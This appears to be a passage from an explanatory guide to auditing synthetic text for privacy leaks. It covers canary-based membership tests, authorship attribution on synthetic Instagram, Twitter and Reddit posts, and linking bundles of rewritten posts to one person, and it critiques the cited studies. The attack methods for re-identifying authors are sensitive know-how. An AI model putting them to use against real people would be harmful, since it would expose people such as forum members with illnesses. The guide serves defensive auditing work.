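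More copies of each canary make traces easier to detect but also change the data. On the forum, 500 canaries with 12 copies each would add 6,000 posts to an archive of 40,000, making 13% of the training data artificial. In the SST-2 experiment, a classifier trained on the synthetic reviews labelled 91.5% of real reviews correctly when the source data had no canaries and 89.3% when it contained strange ones. Mitchell and colleagues used ten copies, which took up 6.4% of the Enron data, and note that an operator might prefer fewer in practice.

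They recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, which avoids a second run and tests the model the operator will use. The forum's operator might still prefer a separate run for the audit, to keep nonsensical canaries about liquorice out of a medical dataset. The audit would then measure the procedure but not the published file.

Reference models cost more than canaries, because each one needs its own training run and its own synthetic dataset. On Mitchell and colleagues' hardware, one fine-tuning run took 128 chip-hours and generating the 100,000 emails took 800. Four reference models would therefore add about 3,700 chip-hours, against 128 for a second model trained on the synthetic text. (The held-out search that Amin and colleagues proposed needs neither.)

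The extra work may also bring little benefit. Sun and colleagues tested attackers who had only the released text, attackers who also had additional real records, and attackers who could use the generator to make reference datasets. On average, the additional records raised the AUC by 0.009, and access to the generator gave no measurable gain. However, they picked the best of 32 measures separately for each attacker, so an auditor who relies on one measure may benefit more from a correction.

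The best temperature for the canaries depends on how the operator fine-tunes. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With the smallest set that Mitchell and colleagues tried, a model with 1 billion parameters most easily memorised canaries written at T = 0.8 or 1. With a set 16 times as large, the best temperature was 2. An auditor who doesn't know the operator's fine-tuning setup should plant canaries of several temperatures.

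### Repeated canaries and real members

Members may sign many posts with the same motto, but hardly anyone posts the same 50-word message 12 times. Repeated canaries can show that a leak is possible, but not how exposed a member's single post is. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using them to test secrets that a small group shares.

Repeating a canary also affects how to read ε, because the per-post limits add up. Suppose the operator promises ε = 1 per post, and an audit with ten copies of each canary finds that ε is at least 5. The promise allows ε up to 10 for ten copies, so the audit hasn't disproved it.

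Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by inserting real records once. Their targets were unusual records from four collections, and they re-ran the attacks from *The Canary's Echo* alongside their own 32 measures. After ordinary fine-tuning, the AUCs were:

| Source text | Best attack from *The Canary's Echo* | Best of 32 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about drug side effects | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Financial news | 0.65 | 0.79 |
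| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| EU legal documents | 0.71 | 0.83 |

One occurrence was therefore enough to leave a clear trace, whereas three copies left almost none in the Enron experiment. Dataset size probably explains much of the difference. The largest of these four collections has 5,102 records, so each record had far more influence than one email among 466,000. The forum, with 40,000 posts, is between the two in size, so its auditor can't assume either result.

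Measured leakage also depends on how "unusual" records are chosen. For the hospital summaries, Sun and colleagues first selected records whose text differed most from the rest, and the best AUC was 0.64. When they instead selected patients with at least eight additional conditions, the best AUC was 0.77. A forum member with a rare combination of illnesses may be exposed even if their post reads like any other. The auditor should plant some canaries that describe rare combinations in plain language, and should report results for canaries planted once separately from results for repeated ones.

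### Why a low score doesn't prove safety

A successful attack proves that the synthetic text leaks at least as much as the attack detected, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attack was weak. An auditor who used only word pairs on the Enron emails would have caught 1.5% of the T = 2 canaries, close to the rate from guessing, and might have approved the file, even though a second model could identify one-third of those canaries from it.

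Weak canaries can mislead in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model with so little added noise that the formal privacy guarantee was practically worthless. They attacked the model directly, using canaries that had each appeared once. Only canaries written by a model at a chosen temperature revealed a leak above the researchers' threshold for concern. An auditor using random tokens, real emails or any other established type would have seen no reason to reject that level of noise.

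The same caution applies to a result in *The Canary's Echo*. When Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 8, the word-pair attack's AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, and they conclude that differential privacy is a strong defence. But they tested it on the strange canaries, where the attack had reached only 0.53 to 0.65 without protection. For SNLI, the attack was close to guessing before they added noise, so the SNLI result is little evidence that the defence works.

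A canary score can also overstate the risk to most members. The second model caught 32.7% of the T = 2 canaries but only 12.3% of real emails with the same number of copies. The score is a lower bound on the worst leak, and the auditor shouldn't present it as the chance that an attacker will identify an average member.

### Tests that detect machine-written text

Model-written canaries create a further problem if the controls come from elsewhere. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) showed in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that common membership tests can misclassify machine-written text as training data.

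The researchers ran five tests on GPT-Neo 2.7B. The simplest one, which uses only the probability the model gives to a text, had an AUC of 0.66 when both the members and the non-members were human-written Wikipedia passages. They then replaced each non-member with Llama 3.1's continuation of its first 30 tokens, and the AUC fell to 0.20. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the test usually rated the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than passages GPT-Neo had trained on. With continuations by GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.39.

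Language models write by choosing probable tokens, so the text they produce tends to get high probability from other language models too. A test that uses high probability as a sign that text was in the training data will therefore flag model-written text.

One of the five tests compares a text's probability with how well the text compresses, and its AUC stayed above 0.5. Naseh and Mireshghallah regard it as more robust. But on Wikipedia its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.96 when Llama 2 wrote the non-members, even though the members and the model under test had not changed. Its scores probably also depended on who wrote the text, which made the test look much better than it was.

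Using model-written posts as controls in place of held-out forum posts could hide a real leak or suggest one that doesn't exist, depending on the test. Zhao and colleagues, who used synthetic controls deliberately, needed an additional classifier to cancel out the difference between human and machine writing.

An auditor can make the same mistake with canaries. If the auditor plants machine-written posts and uses members' real posts as controls, a second model trained on the synthetic text may give the canaries higher probabilities even if the generator never trained on them. The auditor can prevent this by tossing a coin to decide whether each canary is planted or held back as a control, so that both groups come from the same model, prompt and temperature. An auditor judging somebody else's test can ask for the scores to be recalculated using synthetic text from a generator that received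 no canaries. If the "planted" group still scores higher than the controls, the test is measuring a difference between the groups that training didn't cause.

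## Testing whether synthetic posts can be traced to their authors

A synthetic file can pass a search for copied text and still reveal who wrote the source text. To test for this, the auditor imitates an attacker by training a program (an attributor) on real writing by a set of candidates, running it on the synthetic posts, and counting how often it identifies the person whose writing was used to make each one.

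### What each method picks up

Suppose that Ruth, the forum member who also writes on a gardening site, has posted one of these messages on each:

> So, week three on the new tablets (20 mg) and still no sleep. Naturally, the cat sleeps fine.

> So, second try with the tomatoes (6 plants) and still no fruit. Naturally, the slugs eat fine.

The oldest methods, stylometric attributors, turn each post into a list of numbers, such as words per sentence and counts of punctuation marks and emojis. Ruth's two posts have 18 and 17 words, and each has two sentences, two commas and one pair of brackets. Their lists are almost the same, but many other short posts have similar lists.

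N-grams are runs of neighbouring words or characters. The two posts share three word pairs ("and still", "still no" and "naturally the"). Character runs such as "So," and "s (" show how Ruth opens a post and where she puts a bracket.

TF-IDF gives each word a weight that rises as the word gets rarer:

weight = count in the post × log(number of posts / number of posts that contain the word)

In an archive of 40,000 posts, TF-IDF gives a word found in 8,000 of them a weight of 1.6 each time it occurs. If "naturally" is in 40 posts, its weight is 6.9, and if "tomatoes" is in four, its weight is 9.2. TF-IDF therefore gives a high weight to Ruth's favourite word, but a higher one to the vegetables she writes about.

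A fine-tuned transformer is a pretrained language model that has been trained further to give each candidate a probability. Because nobody chooses which clues it uses, it may learn that Ruth follows a complaint with a dry aside, which no simple count would capture, or that she grows tomatoes. A tester can't tell from the model's accuracy which kind of clue it used.

Author embeddings work without training on the candidates' writing. A model learns from many other people's writing to turn texts into lists of numbers that are close together for texts by the same writer and far apart for texts by different writers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six such models on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. The best, a version of LUAR trained on Reddit, distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.96.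 Each reviewer's texts were about different kinds of product, so a shared subject can't explain the result. However, the reviews were about 700 words long, far longer than most forum posts.

An auditor should choose the embedding model by testing candidates on posts like those being audited. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of representing student forum posts and kept the one that best separated pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students.

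### Running the test on the forum

If the operator rewrites posts one at a time, the test has five steps:

1. Choose the candidates, and collect real posts by each of them that the generator will never receive.
2. Train the attributor on most of these posts and keep the rest for testing. Put all posts from one conversation on the same side, so that the attributor can't succeed by recognising the conversation.
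3. Measure its accuracy on the real test posts.
4. Run it on the source posts.
5. Run it on the synthetic posts, and count an answer as correct if it names the member whose post the model rewrote.

An attributor that fails on real posts can't show that the synthetic ones are safe. Step 4 matters because the source posts may be easier or harder to attribute than the test posts, and the fairest comparison is between each source post and its own rewrite. The auditor should also run step 5 on all of a member's synthetic posts together, since *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* points out that real attackers combine posts.

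Training on other forum posts gives the attributor an advantage that many attackers lack. An employer, for example, may have only a member's emails, and *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) notes that attribution gets much harder when the known writing differs in topic or genre. If some members agree to supply emails or posts from elsewhere, the auditor can also test attribution using those.

### Tari and Iamnitchi's test on Instagram posts

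In *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets*, Tari and Iamnitchi (2026) ran a similar test on about 116,000 Instagram posts by 132 Dutch influencers. About half the posts are in Dutch and half in English, and the median post has 14 words. Each influencer wrote between 15 and 6,018 posts.

They set aside 1,216 posts as source text, with at least one from every author, and trained four attributors on 80% of the others. On the remaining 20%, the results were:

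| Attributor | Accuracy, 33 most prolific authors | Accuracy, all 132 | Macro-F1, all 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric counts | 43% | 32% | 0.13 |
| Frequent word pairs and triples | 49% | 38% | 0.18 |
| TF-IDF | 71% | 58% | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned transformer | 90% | 81% | 0.58 |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each author and then averages over authors, so someone with 15 posts counts as much as someone with 6,018. RoBERTa's score of 0.58 is much lower than its accuracy, which means it recognises the prolific authors well and many of the others badly. In the paper's table, every combination of RoBERTa with the simpler features did worse than RoBERTa alone, although the paper describes marginal improvements.

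OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1 then produced synthetic posts. One prompt gave the model real posts and instructions to write new ones with the same content and writing style. The other instructed it to act as a famous twentieth-century writer, such as Ernest Hemingway or Virginia Woolf, and rewrite the posts in that writer's voice without changing their meaning.

The next table shows how often RoBERTa identified the right author. It also gives three of the paper's measures of fidelity, which is how closely the synthetic posts resemble real ones.

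| Posts | Right author named | Hashtags per post | Words per post | Topics shared with real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, examples | 29.7% | 2.00 | 19.5 | 17 |
| Gemini, persona | 22.8% | 1.28 | 34.9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, persona | 22.2% | 0.85 | 29.3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, examples | 21.4% | 1.38 | 17.2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 21.0% | 1.41 | 22.4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, persona | 16.5% | 0.71 | 25.2 | 5 |
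| Real posts | 81% | 2.89 | 35.4 | |

The six synthetic results average 22.3%, a little below the "roughly 25%" in the paper's text.

### Why the persona prompt failed with GPT-4o

The persona prompt is based on an idea from k-anonymity, which requires every record in a table to look the same as at least k − 1 others. If Hemingway's voice replaces the voices of 13 influencers, their posts should be hard to tell apart. Attribution fell by 6.9 percentage points with Gemini and 4.9 with DeepSeek, but rose by 1.2 with GPT-4o.

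That rise is probably due to chance, because it amounts to only about 15 posts if each synthetic set was about as large as the sample of 1,216 posts. The prompt gave no protection with GPT-4o, but there's little reason to think it did harm.

Tari and Iamnitchi suggest that GPT-4o's personas were too loose. They measured whether each model's posts in a given literary voice were closer together than its posts in general. This was true for nine of the ten voices with DeepSeek, eight with Gemini and five with GPT-4o. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on three models.

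### The claimed trade-off with fidelity

According to the paper's abstract, higher fidelity coincides with greater privacy leakage. The results at the two extremes fit this pattern. Posts from Gemini with examples kept the most hashtags and topics and were the easiest to attribute, while posts from DeepSeek with personas kept the fewest hashtags, tied for the fewest topics and were the hardest to attribute.

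The rest of the evidence is mixed. With GPT-4o, the example prompt preserved more topics than the persona prompt but led to slightly fewer correct attributions. DeepSeek with examples came closest to the real mix of positive, neutral and negative posts, yet its attribution rate was below average. With all three models, the persona posts were closer in length to the originals than the example-prompt posts were, but with two of them they were harder to attribute. Of the nine text traits the paper compares, Gemini with examples came closest to the real posts on only one, the number of hashtags.

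In the tables, posts that kept the original hashtags and topics tended to be easier to attribute, though that pattern rests on only six data points. The tables don't establish a general trade-off between realism and privacy. A file that reads badly may still expose people, and making it more realistic in some harmless respect, such as length, won't necessarily expose them.

### Baselines for the attribution rate

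RoBERTa picked the correct author from 132 candidates 22.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. A stronger baseline is to always name the most prolific influencer, who wrote about 5% of all the posts. That might be right about 5% of the time, though the source sample wasn't exactly proportional, so the true figure could differ somewhat. RoBERTa was about four times as accurate as this baseline, so the synthetic posts still leak information about who wrote the originals.

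The fall from 81% is harder to interpret because that figure comes from other real posts, and Tari and Iamnitchi report no result for the 1,216 source posts. Their sampling method took extra posts from authors whose writing varied more, and these posts are probably harder to attribute. If so, some of the fall comes from the choice of source posts rather than from the synthetic text.

There are also reasons to think a determined attacker could beat 22%. RoBERTa had trained only on human writing, and the synthetic posts lie far from the real ones in the paper's plots. An attacker could have a similar model rewrite the candidates' known posts, then train the attributor on the rewrites so that it learns which features of their writing survive. Tari and Iamnitchi didn't try this. They also describe their attacker as multilingual, although RoBERTa-large learnt mainly from English text and half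 the posts are Dutch.

### Style or subject

Tari and Iamnitchi interpret the remaining accuracy as evidence that synthetic posts retain "detectable stylistic traces". Their results point at least as strongly to subject matter. TF-IDF, which relies on vocabulary, was nearly twice as accurate on real posts as the counts of stylistic habits. The persona prompt asked for the same meaning in a novelist's voice, which should have removed most of an influencer's style, but RoBERTa still named the right author for 16.5% to 22.8% of the posts. Influencers also tend to have a niche and a brand, so one who tags the same running shoes every week remains easy to recognise even when the posts are rewritten in Hemingway's style.

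Separating style from topic is difficult in general. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether it can be done, and cites a study in which many supposedly topic-neutral features varied with topic. One partial remedy is to control for topic during training. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes how Wegmann and colleagues trained a style embedding on Reddit messages, using conversation or subreddit labels as a stand-in for topic. If messages by different authors come from the same conversation, the model can't tell them apart by topic alone.

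An auditor can also measure how often a text's subject alone identifies its author. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 34 new papers on language processing. The model Claude Opus 5.5 was given five keywords about each paper and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model had the full text and had to name an author, it succeeded for 76% of the papers. The 76% isn't strictly comparable because the task also changed, but keywords alone were clearly much less effective than the fuller texts.

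The operator needs to know whether style or subject gave an author away to choose the right fix, even though it makes no difference to the person exposed. Deleting hashtags and account names is easy and might remove much of the risk, whereas rewriting every post in a neutral style may do little for a member who is the only beekeeper on the forum. The auditor should therefore run the attack twice, once on the posts as they are and once with hashtags, names, links and distinctive subject words removed.

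### The 2016 study of synthetic tweets

The closest thing to that second run is in *Using Neural Generative Models to Release Synthetic Twitter Corpora* (2016). Ororbia, Linder and Snoke took tweets by 627 users from an existing collection, set aside 99 from each user for release, and gave the attacker the other 386,684. They tried 20 attacks, pairing each of five sets of features with each of four classifiers. The best attack used word pairs and ranked the right person first for 82% of users. When they deleted all hashtags and account names from the release, the figure dropped to 52%.

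That drop of 30 points is direct evidence that attribution depends heavily on tags, at least on Twitter. The drop reflects habit as well as subject, since some people are fond of hashtags. Even so, 52% is still very high with 627 candidates, so much of the signal lay in ordinary words.

The synthetic tweets came from small neural networks that wrote one character at a time and had separate parameters for each user, because the aim was to preserve every user's own vocabulary. The best attack then gave these results:

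| Released tweets | Right user ranked first |
|---|---|
| Original | 82% |
| Without hashtags and account names | 52% |
| Same, translated into Arabic and back | 35% |
| Synthetic, three networks at temperature 1 | 31% to 53% |
| Synthetic, three networks at temperature 1.75 | 8% to 30% |

The abstract reports that the networks significantly lowered the risk compared with earlier methods, with few drawbacks. At temperature 1, however, only one of the three networks did better than translation. The lowest figure, 8%, came from a network that protected privacy by garbling the text; its sample output at that setting included "micror liden by did masqs".

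These rates are mostly higher than Tari and Iamnitchi's, despite the larger number of candidates. The attacker had 99 tweets per user and averaged them into a single profile, while RoBERTa classified each Instagram post separately.

The 2016 paper reported 20 attribution attacks on 15 synthetic versions of a Twitter collection. Tari and Iamnitchi don't cite it, and they describe their own study as, as far as they know, the first systematic study of attribution as an attack on synthetic social-media text. Their study can fairly be called an early test of posts written by large language models, but the attack and the idea of plotting risk against usefulness are both older.

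### Authors whose posts were not used

None of these figures measures how often the attributor would name someone whose posts the generator never received, because all 132 candidates contributed source text. RoBERTa also had to pick one of them for every post, so it would probably attribute a synthetic post about vegan baking to the candidate who wrote about vegan baking, even if the generator had used someone else's posts. Tari and Iamnitchi don't raise this problem.

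At 22% accuracy, nearly four in five names are wrong, so an attacker can't assume that any one name is correct. On a forum about an illness, each wrong name falsely labels somebody as ill. Such a match is a phantom disclosure in which the false detail is a person's identity rather than a phone number.

The auditor can correct for this with the coin toss used in the search for copied details. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin for each of 100 members, so that 50 supply source text and 50 don't. The attributor has real writing from all 100. If it attributes 650 of 1,000 synthetic posts to members who supplied text and 350 to members who didn't, about 350 of the first group's matches are probably coincidence too, and roughly 300 are due to the use of their posts. As with copied details, the significance test has to treat each member as a single coin toss.

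This design also works for a fine-tuned model, where the five-step test can't be scored because no synthetic post has a single source. The auditor can still check whether the attributor names members from the training half more often than members from the other half.

People with a large public footprint complicate these tests because a model may already have learned their style in pretraining. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a subreddit, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. They then showed it each comment separately and asked who had written it. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. A model can thus produce a recognisable post without any of the person's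 writing in its prompt, and influencers are the kind of people whose writing might have been in its pretraining data.

### Poor imitations can still identify someone

Several studies report that language models imitate ordinary people's writing badly, which might reassure an operator. Two examples are *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) and *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three of that person's reviews and asked for a new one on another subject. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the real reviews was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs. Five of the six models succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

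But that is authorship verification, which tests whether two texts have the same author. Attribution only finds the candidate whose writing is closest. If a synthetic post is at a distance of 0.45 from Ruth's writing and at least 0.50 from everybody else's, it fails as an imitation of Ruth, but she still ranks first.

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed as the author 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the reviews it had been shown, compared with 58 between two halves of the reviewers' own writing. A prompt that forbade copying reduced this only to 690. In some sentences the model changed only the product, so that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" became a complaint about "the developers". Tari and Iamnitchi do not report searching for copied text, so copying may also explain part of their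 result for Gemini with examples. An auditor who gets a high attribution rate should remove posts with copied passages and run the attributor again.

### A framework that scores preserved style as a merit

Researchers who build synthetic datasets often want to keep people's writing style. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text* (Chim, Ive and Liakata, 2025) proposes scoring such data on how well it preserves meaning, how well it preserves style, and how far its wording diverges from the source, as a proxy for privacy. Higher scores are better on all three.

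One of Chim and colleagues' style measures compares embeddings from a model trained to tell whether two Reddit posts have the same author. A synthetic post scores higher the more its style resembles the original author's, and an attributor exploits the same resemblance. Chim and colleagues write that preserving meaning and style is in tension with privacy. They still want to preserve style because features such as hesitations in transcribed speech can be signs of a psychiatric condition, and because classifiers trained on data that kept more of the style often did better.

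They also measured the risk, using 500 series of posts ("timelines") from TalkLife, a peer-support site for mental health. After rewriting each timeline in several ways, they tried to find its author among 37,900 users:

| Rewriting method | Style score | Authors found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits meant to hide the author | 0.86 | 99% |
| Translation into German and back | 0.83 | 97% |
| Paraphrasing by a small model | 0.69 | 45% |
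| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.68 | 73% |
| Paraphrasing with similar syntax | 0.61 | 35% |
| Paraphrasing by LLaMA-2 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Rewriting with differential-privacy noise | 0.50 | 0% |

A researcher who picked the method with the best style score would have released a file from which almost everyone could be identified. The rule-based editor won a competition for hiding authorship, but it changes so little that it hid almost nobody here. The noisy method protected people by losing the meaning of their posts. In an example from another collection, a sentence about ordering a wild boar burger came out as "I don't know what I'm going to do with".

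These percentages reflect overlap with the source posts as well as style. The attack matched posts that had many three-character runs in common, and it searched the users' full histories, including the posts that the methods had rewritten. It is closer to a fuzzy search for copies than to recognising someone from their other writing. Chim and colleagues call it a worst case. It fits an attacker who has scraped the whole site, but an employer with only a patient's emails would identify far fewer people. An operator who uses the framework should keep the style score as a measure of usefulness and add an attribution test in which the attributor never receives the source posts.

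### Attackers without a list of candidates

All the tests so far give the attacker a list of names, but recent models can sometimes name an author without one. Desai and colleagues showed Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments, all newer than its training data, and asked for the username. The model had no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. It was right for 31% of the comments overall, 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same subreddit during the past year, and 2% of those by people who hadn't posted there in that year.

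Rewriting the comments partly protected their authors. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 16.8% of the original comments, and 10.4% after Google's Gemini 4 Argon had rewritten them to make the style less identifiable.

An attacker with a low average can still be sure of some answers. Across the public texts in the study, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. An attacker can act on the confident answers and ignore the others. The auditor should report how accurate the most confident attributions are, which Tari and Iamnitchi don't do. The auditor should also try at least one current general-purpose model alongside the trained attributor. Most members of a small private forum have probably written too little in public for such a model to identify them. The exceptions are members who also post a lot elsewhere under a name that people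 can look up.

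## Linking many posts and outside facts to one person

An attacker who can't identify someone from one synthetic post may be able to do so from sixteen. On the forum, this depends partly on how the operator labels the posts. Researchers who want to follow patients over several months need to know which posts belong together, so the operator might invent a username for each member and publish all the rewrites of that member's posts under it. An attacker could then examine those posts together without first having to work out which ones share an author.

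### How weak signals add up

Suppose that a typical post by Ruth is 1.5 times as likely to come from her as from anyone else, and that the attacker has 250 equally likely candidates. After one post, the probability that Ruth is the author is 1.5 / (1.5 + 249), or 0.6%. If 16 posts each provide the same amount of independent evidence, the factors multiply to 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, and the probability becomes

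657 / (657 + 249) ≈ 73%

The probability usually rises more slowly than this because real posts overlap. For example, three posts about the same relapse repeat much of the same evidence.

In *Keep It Private*, Bao and Carpuat (2024) measured how the number of comments affects authorship attribution on Reddit. They took comments by 100 users and used the author-embedding model LUAR to search for the same users' other comments among those of 68,000 people. The right person was among the top eight candidates in 2% of cases with one comment per user, and in 93% with 16 comments. Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time.

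Much of the signal came from formatting. Removing line breaks, repeated spaces and repeated punctuation (and, judging by the sample output, capital letters) cut the 93% to 30%. Translating the comments into German and back cut the 93% only to 56%.

### Rewriting one post at a time

Bao and Carpuat's own defence, KiP, is a language model they trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite posts. A rewrite earned a higher reward if LUAR placed it far from the original, if it kept the original's meaning, and if it read as grammatical English. With 16 comments per user rewritten by either of the two best versions of KiP, LUAR put the right person in the top eight only 2% to 4% of the time.

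JAMDEC (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is a method for rewriting text that needs no training. It picks out the keywords of a sentence, has a small language model write many sentences containing them, and discards those that change the meaning or break the grammar. The researchers tested it on groups of only three to ten authors, so we can infer little from their results about a forum with thousands.

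Both methods rewrite each post separately. Each rewrite can look harmless even when the whole set shares a habit, such as ending with a question.

### Choosing rewrites for a whole account

Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer designed a method for this problem, described in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*. Their method, AAST, has four steps:

1. A summarising model writes several shorter versions of each post, and the program picks one that keeps the original's meaning and mood.
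2. A language model (Mistral-Small or Phi-4) writes four new posts from the shorter version, without seeing the original.
3. The program discards the two whose style is closest to the original's.
4. It chooses between the remaining two by their effect on the whole bundle.

For the fourth step, the researchers divide each account's posts into two bundles. The program tries each candidate in its place in the bundle, converts the bundle into an embedding, and calculates

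score = 0.6 × similarity to the account's other bundle − 0.4 × similarity to other people's bundles

where the last term is the average over the eight most similar bundles from other accounts. The lower score wins. Suppose one candidate gives Ruth's bundle similarities of 0.80 and 0.70, and the other gives 0.75 and 0.72. Their scores are 0.200 and 0.162, so the program picks the second, which makes Ruth's two bundles less alike and moves this one closer to the crowd. If the scores are nearly equal, it takes the candidate that shares fewer short runs of characters with the other bundle.

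With two candidates for each of 32 posts, there are more than four billion combinations. AAST goes through the posts once and changes one at a time rather than trying every combination, so it may miss the best one.

### The test on 250 accounts

The researchers tested the methods on posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users and on blog entries from 2004 by 250 bloggers. Each account supplied two bundles of the same size, with one to 16 posts in each, and each method rewrote both. In the attribution attack, LUAR took one bundle from an account and ranked all the accounts by how similar their other bundle was to it. The table shows how often the right account was among the top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance (8 of 250).

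| Text | Reddit, 1 post | Reddit, 8 posts | Reddit, 16 posts | Blogs, 1 post | Blogs, 8 posts | Blogs, 16 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 45.6% | 100% | 100% | 52.4% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| KiP | 17.6% | 86.4% | 97.8% | 12.8% | 73.2% | 94.0% |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 41.6% | 74.8% | 12.8% | 52.0% | 83.6% |
| AAST with Phi-4, no joint selection | 14.5% | 53.3% | 75.1% | 8.9% | 46.9% | 73.2% |
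| AAST with Mistral-Small | 2.9% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 2.4% | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| AAST with Phi-4 | 3.6% | 31.8% | 60.7% | 2.0% | 21.3% | 61.4% |

After AAST, attribution of single posts is no better than guessing, so a tester who looked only at those would have concluded that AAST gives complete protection. With bundles of 16 blog entries, even the best version of AAST left the right account in the top eight 61.4% of the time, about 19 times the chance rate. The paper doesn't report how often the right account came first, but it can't have been more than 41% of the time, because the average of 1 divided by the account's rank was 0.41 for the same bundles.

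RUPTA, a general-purpose method for anonymising text with a language model, did much worse. With 16 posts, the right account was in the top eight at least 98% of the time on both collections.

The researchers also ran a verification attack on pairs of bundles. With 16 Reddit posts in each bundle, the attack's AUC was 0.90 for the originals, 0.93 for KiP, 0.81 for JAMDEC and 0.64 to 0.67 for AAST. KiP's rewrites were slightly easier to link than the originals, both here and on the blogs, where the AUC was 0.85 for KiP and 0.82 for the originals.

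Joint selection helped at every bundle size. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer call it the main source of the privacy gain, but ordinary rewriting appears to have contributed more in their results. With 16 Reddit posts, rewriting alone lowered the top-eight rate from 100% to 75.1%, and joint selection lowered it by a further 14 points. On the blogs, rewriting lowered the rate by 26 points and joint selection by another 12.

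AAST also shortened the posts, from an average of 159 words to 107 in the Reddit test with single posts, so the attacker had a third less text to work with. JAMDEC protected posts partly by losing their original subject. In one example, it turned a request for information about a parent's disease into an appeal for money.

### Reasons the test may flatter AAST

AAST uses LUAR to choose its rewrites, and the main attack uses LUAR to link them. The researchers therefore added an attack based on runs of characters and words, which AAST doesn't use to choose rewrites. Given 16 posts rewritten by AAST, this attack put the right account in the top eight 22% to 26% of the time on Reddit and 21% to 30% on the blogs. These rates were lower than for KiP or JAMDEC, which is good evidence that AAST's advantage doesn't depend on LUAR. But this attack is weaker than the main one, reaching only 79% on the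 original Reddit posts and 84% on the original blog posts. It still did about seven times better than chance on AAST's rewrites.

A more serious problem is that AAST is given the two bundles the attacker will compare and chooses rewrites that make those two less alike. An attacker with all 32 posts could divide them differently, for instance by taking alternate posts from each bundle, and the two new bundles might be much more alike. The researchers report no such test. The forum's auditor should try many random divisions of each account's posts, including ones that the rewriting program never used.

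The test also left out a step in which AAST replaces usernames, links, hashtags, numbers, emojis and repeated punctuation with placeholders before rewriting. The researchers left it off for Reddit and blogs because it removes useful content. Switching it on cut their score for preserved meaning from 72.6 to 50.6, but it also cut the top-eight rate for 16 Reddit posts from 63.7% to 13.5%. The size of the drop in the top-eight rate suggests that much of what linked the bundles was in these details. Some of them are habits, but numbers can also be facts, such as a person's age or the size of a debt.

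AAST can also add random noise when it chooses among the shortened versions of a post. At the strongest setting (ε = 1), the top-eight rate for 16 Reddit posts fell from 60.7% to 53.4%. The researchers make clear that ε covers only that choice, so an operator can't advertise the finished file as differentially private.

### Linking synthetic posts to each other or to real writing

In the 250-account test, both bundles are synthetic, so a successful attack shows that two sets of synthetic posts came from the same person but doesn't name that person. This matters if the forum's operator publishes a new file every year with new usernames, because an attacker could link Ruth's 2025 posts to her 2026 posts. A clue to her name in either year would then expose her in both.

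The same difference helps explain why KiP seems to work well in one study and badly in the other. Bao and Carpuat compared rewritten comments with users' unaltered ones, and found the right person at most 4% of the time for the best versions. In the later test, the attacker compared rewrites with other rewrites and succeeded 97.8% of the time. A method can change a person's writing a lot but in a consistent way, so that two sets of rewrites from that person still resemble each other. The later test also had 250 candidates instead of 68,000, which made the attacker's task much easier.

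To identify the person behind synthetic posts, an attacker usually needs samples of that person's real writing, which may be of a different kind. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer tested this with articles and tweets by 500 journalists, taken from *CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025). The attacker tried to match synthetic tweets to real articles, or synthetic articles to real tweets. The top eight matches included the right journalist in 5.0% to 7.5% of cases with AAST and Mistral-Small, 7.3% to 11.3% with JAMDEC, and 8.4% to 14.7% with KiP. If all 500 journalists were candidates, chance would give 1.6%.

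These low rates can't all be due to the rewriting, because the task is hard even with unaltered text. *CROSSNEWS* found that existing methods do poorly when the genre changes, and the AAST paper gives no cross-genre result for the original articles and tweets. The difficulty also depends on how different the genres are. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), which mainly tests German texts, found that reviews and forum posts by the same person were easier to match with each other than with stories. Ruth's gardening posts may therefore be more useful to an attacker than her work emails.

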